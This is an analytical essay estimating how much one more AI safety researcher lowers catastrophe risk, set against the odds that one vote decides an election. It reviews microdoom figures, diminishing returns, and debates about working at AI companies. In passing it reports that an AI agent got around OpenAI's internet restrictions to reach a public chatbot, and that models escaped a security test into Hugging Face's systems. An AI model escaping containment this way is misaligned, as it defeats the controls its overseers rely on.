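The contribution is small because the student expected only 3.6 years between graduation and the arrival of AI that could replace human researchers. The estimate puts the student's output at 30% of an average researcher's for the first two years and 70% for the remaining 1.6.

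Multiplying these inputs, with logarithmic returns, gives a chance of about 1 in 54 million. The student instead published the result as a sum of money. The student counted 90 billion people at stake, including future generations, and estimated that the career was worth as much as $13.6 million in donations to charities that save a life for $4,000. Those donations would save 3,400 lives, which out of 90 billion implies a chance of 1 in 26 million. The twofold difference between the two estimates is small compared with the effect of the student's mistake about the risk.

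A member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, not 0.75%. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could no longer trace the lower number. With 25% and no other changes, the chance rises to about 1 in 790,000. The student left the post as it was, but now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Other readers complained that the post's model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm, and that it compares the career with donations to global health when donations to AI safety might do more good.

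Another recent estimate is a guess at what the whole field will achieve, divided by the number of researchers. In its middle case, 2,500 people have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points over five years, which is 10 microdooms each. In its low case, 10,000 people work for 20 years for a 1% chance of lowering it by one percentage point, which is a hundredth of a microdoom each. Both figures are averages, so an additional researcher would contribute less if returns diminish. One reader asked whether most safety researchers work on catastrophic risks or mainly on making products safer. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the 2,000 or so current researchers do worthwhile work should adjust the numbers.

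### Comparison with Wiblin's guess

Five of the seven estimates below are higher than the top of Wiblin's range for a talented person's whole career, and the other two fall within it.

| Estimate | Microdooms | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model, average with unequal researchers | 286 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 2023 model, one more person among 350 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2023 model, one more person among 1,400 | 12 | 1 in 81,000 |
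| Recent guess about the whole field, middle case | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Student's model with a 25% risk | 1.3 | 1 in 790,000 |
| Student's model as published | 0.04 | 1 in 26 million |
| Recent guess about the whole field, low case | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |
| Wiblin's guess | 1 to 0.001 | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion |

The highest estimate is more than 28,000 times the lowest. For comparison, two people who separately estimated the chance that one Pennsylvania vote would decide the 2024 presidential election came within about 15% of each other.

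Some of the spread comes from mixing averages with marginal contributions and long careers with short ones. But most of the difference between the 2023 model and the student's original one comes from the assumed level of risk. Doubling the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points in the 2023 model, 32 times the 0.0375 points from doubling the research in the student's original model. With the corrected risk of 25%, the student's model gives 1.25 points per doubling, close to the 2023 figure. Both numbers are guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

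The 2023 model's author concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. With 1,100 people in the field, that is true only if 100,000 people could lower the risk by about 1.3 percentage points or more. Many people would accept this, but it is impossible if the total risk is only 0.38%, the median expert forecast in a large 2022 tournament.

### What anyone has measured

People have counted the researchers in the field, though their counts differ by a factor of about three. The student's figure for junior researchers also rests on data. In a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, the less productive half of the staff produced about 15% of the publications, so they averaged about 30% as many per person as the staff as a whole. Whether this holds for AI safety is unknown, and publishing more does not necessarily reduce risk more.

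Estimates of the risk itself are opinions. In the same tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, eight times the forecasters' figure, even after the two groups had discussed the question.

Every estimate depends on how much additional research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The student looked for evidence and found only a comment under the 2022 estimate, in which a reader mentioned a reduction of 5% to 10% per doubling as an example while explaining how one might correct for diminishing returns.

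Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take calculations like these at face value. In his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness, the more unjustified optimism GiveWell found. He recommended combining each estimate with what one expected beforehand, and giving rougher estimates less weight.

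Suppose someone expects a new researcher to avert about 0.1 microdooms, give or take a factor of ten, and then sees the 2023 model's estimate of 50, which they trust only to within a factor of a hundred. Combining the two in the standard way gives the model's estimate a fifth of the weight on a logarithmic scale, so the central estimate rises only to about 0.35 microdooms. The expected value is higher, at about 3, because it includes a small chance of a very large effect. GiveWell could base its prior expectations on years of checking charities, but the 0.1 for an AI safety researcher is also a guess.

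## Where contributions against AI catastrophe resemble votes and where they do not

Estimates of what one more AI safety researcher achieves vary far more than estimates of the chance that one vote is decisive, partly because elections have several features that efforts to prevent AI catastrophe lack. But one difference makes the case for those efforts much stronger.

| Feature | Election | Work against AI catastrophe | Effect on the case for contributing |
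|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Half the votes | Unknown | Weaker, because no minimum chance is guaranteed |
| Weight of each contribution | Equal | Very unequal | Stronger for a few people, weaker for most |
| People affected per contributor | About 3 | Hundreds of thousands or more | Much stronger |
| Who settles the outcome | All the voters | Perhaps a few companies and governments | Stronger for people close to the decision, weaker for others |
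| Direction | A vote for A always helps A | The work may raise the risk | Weaker |
| Past cases | Thousands | None | Harder to assess |

### An unknown threshold

In an election with two candidates and 10,001 voters, everyone knows beforehand that the winner needs 5,001 votes, whereas nobody knows how much safety work would avert an AI catastrophe, or whether any amount would.

Ord's lower bound on a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote depends on the threshold, which leaves only about n/2 possible vote counts on each side of a tie. Each side's probability of winning is spread over only those counts.

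With safety work, the main uncertainty is how much is needed. Suppose people will do 10,000 researcher-years of work and have a 30% chance of success. Counting in whole years, one more year makes the difference only if solving the problem takes exactly 10,001. Suppose also that the forecast of the amount needed has a single peak.

If the peak is above 10,000, Ord's reasoning still works. The 10,000 smaller amounts have a combined probability of 30%, and 10,001 is at least as likely as any of them, so the extra year has a chance of at least about 1 in 33,000 of making the difference.

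If the peak is below 10,000, the argument has to rely on the larger amounts, which share the other 70% and have no upper limit. The problem might need a billion years of work or have no solution at all, so the chance that it needs exactly 10,001 could be practically zero. The bound therefore fails here, but it can't fail this way in an election, because a candidate never needs more votes than there are voters.

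In the earlier example of a problem that needs between 100 and 1 million researcher-years, with every doubling equally likely, an extra year is most likely to be decisive near the low end of that range. The first 10,000 years have a 50% chance of success, or 1 in 20,000 per year on average, but one more year raises that chance by only 1 in 92,000.

### Unequal contributions

Ord's bound also relies on votes having equal weight. Suppose one investor owns 51 of a company's 100 shares and 49 other people own one each. If a proposal has a 40% chance of passing, applying Ord's formula to the other 99 shares would give each small shareholder at least a 1 in 124 chance of deciding the result. The true chance is zero, because the large investor always decides. The proposal can get up to 48 or at least 51 of the other 99 votes, but never 49 or 50, the totals at which a single vote could matter.

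Contributions to AI safety are also very unequal, and it is hard to tell in advance which will matter. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the risk surged over the following days. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, key staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Nobody could have predicted how many ordinary resignations this one would be worth, and it is still unclear whether the attention has lowered the risk.

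A weaker claim holds without a threshold or equal contributions. If a group has a large effect together and few members, their average effect can't be tiny. Imagine adding the members one at a time and noting how much each changes the risk. The changes must add up to the group's total effect, so

average effect per member = (risk without the group − risk with the group) / number of members

If 3,000 people lower the risk by five percentage points, the average reduction per person is 1 in 60,000, or about 17 microdooms. If some of them achieve nothing, others must achieve more than 17.

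A newcomer might add less than this average, since returns may diminish. The claim also rests on the assumption that the joint effect is large. A candidate would clearly lose if all their supporters stayed home, but sceptics of AI safety work can reasonably ask whether 3,000 people have lowered the risk by five points, or at all.

### Millions of people per contributor

In the earlier voting examples, the result affected about three people for every person who voted. An AI catastrophe could affect all 8 billion people alive, but only thousands of people work on preventing one.

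| Contributors | People affected per contributor (N/n) |
|---|---|
| 100 million voters in a country of 300 million | 3 |
| 10,000 people working on AI safety | 800,000 |
| 3,000 people working on AI safety | 2.7 million |
| 1,100 people working on AI safety | 7.3 million |

The value of a vote was K × (N/n) times the average benefit per person, where N is the number of people affected, n is the number of voters, and K/n is the chance that one vote changes the result. K was 8.3 in the example of a vote worth $250. K is probably much lower for AI safety, where n counts contributors instead of voters, but the larger N/n can more than make up for this. Suppose 3,000 people lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and a newcomer adds only a fifth of the average contribution. The newcomer then has a 1 in 300,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which makes K 0.01. Multiplying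 K by 2.7 million people per contributor gives about 27,000 lives saved in expectation.

A career of 40 hours a week for 40 years takes about 80,000 hours, while voting might take one. Even so, the newcomer saves a third of a life per hour in expectation, which is better than the voter's $250 per hour as long as a life is worth more than about $750.

The newcomer could also do good in other ways. Someone who would otherwise give away $1 million over a career, to charities that save a life for $4,000, would save 250 lives. To match that, a career in AI safety needs a 1 in 32 million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. The average American voter had a similar chance of casting the decisive vote in the 2008 presidential election, but the benefit, a better president, was much smaller.

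The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to voting, because n in an election includes the other side's voters. An equivalent n for AI catastrophe would include everyone who influences whether it happens, such as the engineers who build the systems, the investors who pay for them and the officials who regulate them. If there are a million such people, N/n falls to 8,000, which is still about 2,700 times the figure for the election.

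A high ratio doesn't help someone whose own chance of changing the outcome is practically zero. Most people may be in that position if a few companies and governments decide the outcome among themselves.

### When a few people decide

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During a training run, an AI agent had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused this work without giving anyone outside it a vote.

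Another company may decide differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that in August OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, while Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 22.6%. Making one of them completely safe lowers the total to 18.5%. A drop of four percentage points is a large effect for a change at one company, but most of the risk remains.

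If the outcome depends on a few such decisions, the forecast may have two peaks, one at low risk if companies and governments agree to slow down and one at high risk if they race. In Liron and Enoch's example, a guru's instructions settle the election, and a single vote's chance of being decisive could be as low as 1 in 4.6 billion. But someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the guru's mind has almost the same chance of changing the result, which is about 460,000 times the single vote's chance.

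Similarly, an extra contribution to AI safety may matter less than influence over the people who decide. Suppose a government adviser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading ministers to adopt a policy that would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. The adviser's chance of averting a catastrophe is then 1 in 500,000, or two microdooms, and doesn't depend on the number of researchers.

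Research can also work by influencing decisions. An experiment that reveals a dangerous flaw may lead a company to pause, and its rivals may copy a fix if it is cheap. But if the company's leaders have made up their minds, ten more experiments may achieve no more than one.

Concentration therefore weakens the case for most people but strengthens it for those with access to decision-makers. Thornley's remark that his readers are at most four degrees of separation from presidents and company heads matters more here than in an ordinary election. Liron and Enoch similarly observe that two-peaked forecasts may give some voters a reason to vote and others none.

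The decisions may not stay this concentrated. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. If elected governments take over those decisions, ordinary votes and campaigns like Bores's will matter more. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes another attempt to take decisions away from the companies.

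### Work that raises the risk

A voter may be wrong about which candidate is better, but a vote for A never helps B to win. People who work on AI safety can be wrong both about their goal and about whether their work advances it. Their research may make a dangerous system easier to sell and so speed up its development, or it may take money and talented people away from better projects.

The two doubts multiply. If a person is right about the goal with probability q₁ and right about the direction with probability q₂, the expected value of the work is

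(2q₁ − 1) × (2q₂ − 1)

times what it would be if both were certain, assuming that gains and losses are equally large and the two errors are unrelated. Someone who is 90% sure that slowing AI development would lower the risk, and 75% sure that their work slows it, keeps 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the value.

A calculator from Rethink Priorities assumes by default that a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and that, if it has one, there is a 30% chance the effect is harmful. If gains and losses are equal in size, the project's expected value is 40% of what it would be if its effects were always good.

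The dispute over safety staff at the leading AI companies shows how hard the question is to settle in practice. On 8 October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on them to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. His argument suggests that the work does too little good, but not that it does harm.

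Bengio's argument that the same people are needed elsewhere is closer to a claim of harm. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and he said that organisations like it lack time and people. If a researcher would achieve more there, staying at a company means that less gets achieved overall, even if the work itself is useful. Bengio has an obvious interest in recruiting, but he also admitted that he had once played down the dangers of his own research because he loved the work. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to far more information and resources than outsiders have.

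Benton (2026) gives a similar reason for leaving in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are.

Outside evaluators depend partly on what AI companies let them see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the company's pilot programme appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

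The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the fullest cases for working inside an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He joined even though he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thought Anthropic might well cause or contribute to such a disaster.

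Carlsmith nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, although he was less sure than he would like. For example, a leading AI company can credibly share evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. He also thought that this question does not settle whether he should work there, because one person's work can be good even if the organisation as a whole does harm.

He answered several other objections:

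- Some people think that safety advocates should concentrate on restraining AI companies from outside. Carlsmith supports restraint, but sees it largely as a way to buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do.
- Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's talented people. He accepted this as a real cost, but thought his particular job was better done there.
- Employees may be unable to speak freely. He agreed to get approval for writing about his work at Anthropic, but could otherwise publish his own views.
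- His decision might make people trust the company too much. Partly for this reason, he published his disagreements with it.

Carlsmith is right to separate one employee's effect from the company's, but an employee can also change the company's effect. Suppose a company raises the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, and a safety researcher there lowers it by ten microdooms. If employing the researcher improves the company's reputation or speeds up its work enough to make its contribution to the risk a thousandth larger, that adds ten microdooms and cancels the benefit.

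Later events support both sides. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. Anthropic has since removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks, according to a caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). On the other hand, some staff publicly agreed with Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs, so working at the company had not silenced them.

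Neither Bengio nor Carlsmith gives numbers for a typical researcher, but small differences in them can determine whether the work saves lives on balance. If a researcher has a 30 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 25 in a million chance of causing one, the net effect is a 5 in a million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. That would save 40,000 lives in expectation, a sixth of what the researcher would calculate by ignoring the possible harm. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is 31 in a million instead, the work causes a net 8,000 deaths in expectation.

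The researcher has a 30 in a million chance of helping and a 25 in a million chance of doing harm, which is much the same position as that of a voter who is 55% sure of having picked the better candidate. Raising the estimate of possible harm by a fifth, to 30 in a million, would reduce the expected benefit to zero, and estimates in this field are seldom precise enough to rule that out.

### No series of past catastrophes

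Silver could compare his 2008 forecast with the results in 50 states. Gelman and his colleagues, and Mulligan and Hunter, could draw on tens of thousands of past elections. Nobody can test forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, and if the catastrophe were human extinction, no one would be alive to record the outcome.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of five safe years is 95.1%, and if it is 0.1% a year, the chance is 99.5%. Five safe years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.05. They are even less useful for judging safety work, because the years might have been just as safe without it.

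Near misses are one substitute. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* treats the incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger safety standards. The incident shows that controls can fail at a leading company, and investigators can work out why they failed.

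Near misses are less useful for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe than the chance of a tied election. By Mulligan and Hunter's method, 18 state legislative races with margins of one to nine votes imply about one tie. But nobody knows how many incidents like the one at Hugging Face would precede an AI catastrophe, or whether the catastrophe would resemble them at all. Losses from AI could also vary in size, and a series of smaller disasters would give forecasters more to count.

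The number of known incidents also depends on what companies disclose. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the open letter that Nichols reported, which asked for AI breaches to be made public. If companies agreed, the recorded number would probably rise at first, even if their systems were becoming safer. After that, counting incidents by consistent rules could show whether particular safeguards reduce them.

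New laws are easier to count. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. The laws influenced what the company published, so people who campaigned for them can claim some credit. It is harder to tell whether the laws made OpenAI's models safer, because the company based the framework on safety procedures it already had.

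A law also has to be enforced. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released a new coding model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A court could settle whether the company followed the rules, but its ruling would not show whether the rules prevent catastrophes.

A researcher can also check whether companies adopt a safety method. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of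 capability brings new complexity. For the same reason, a method that works on today's models may not work on the next ones.

For a safety method to avert a catastrophe, a company must adopt it, it must work when needed, and the failure it prevents must be one that would have led to catastrophe. If the chances of these are 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000. Once a company has adopted the method, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. Experiments can help estimate how often the method works, but the chance that the failure would have led to catastrophe would still be a guess. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is 1 in 10 million even after adoption.
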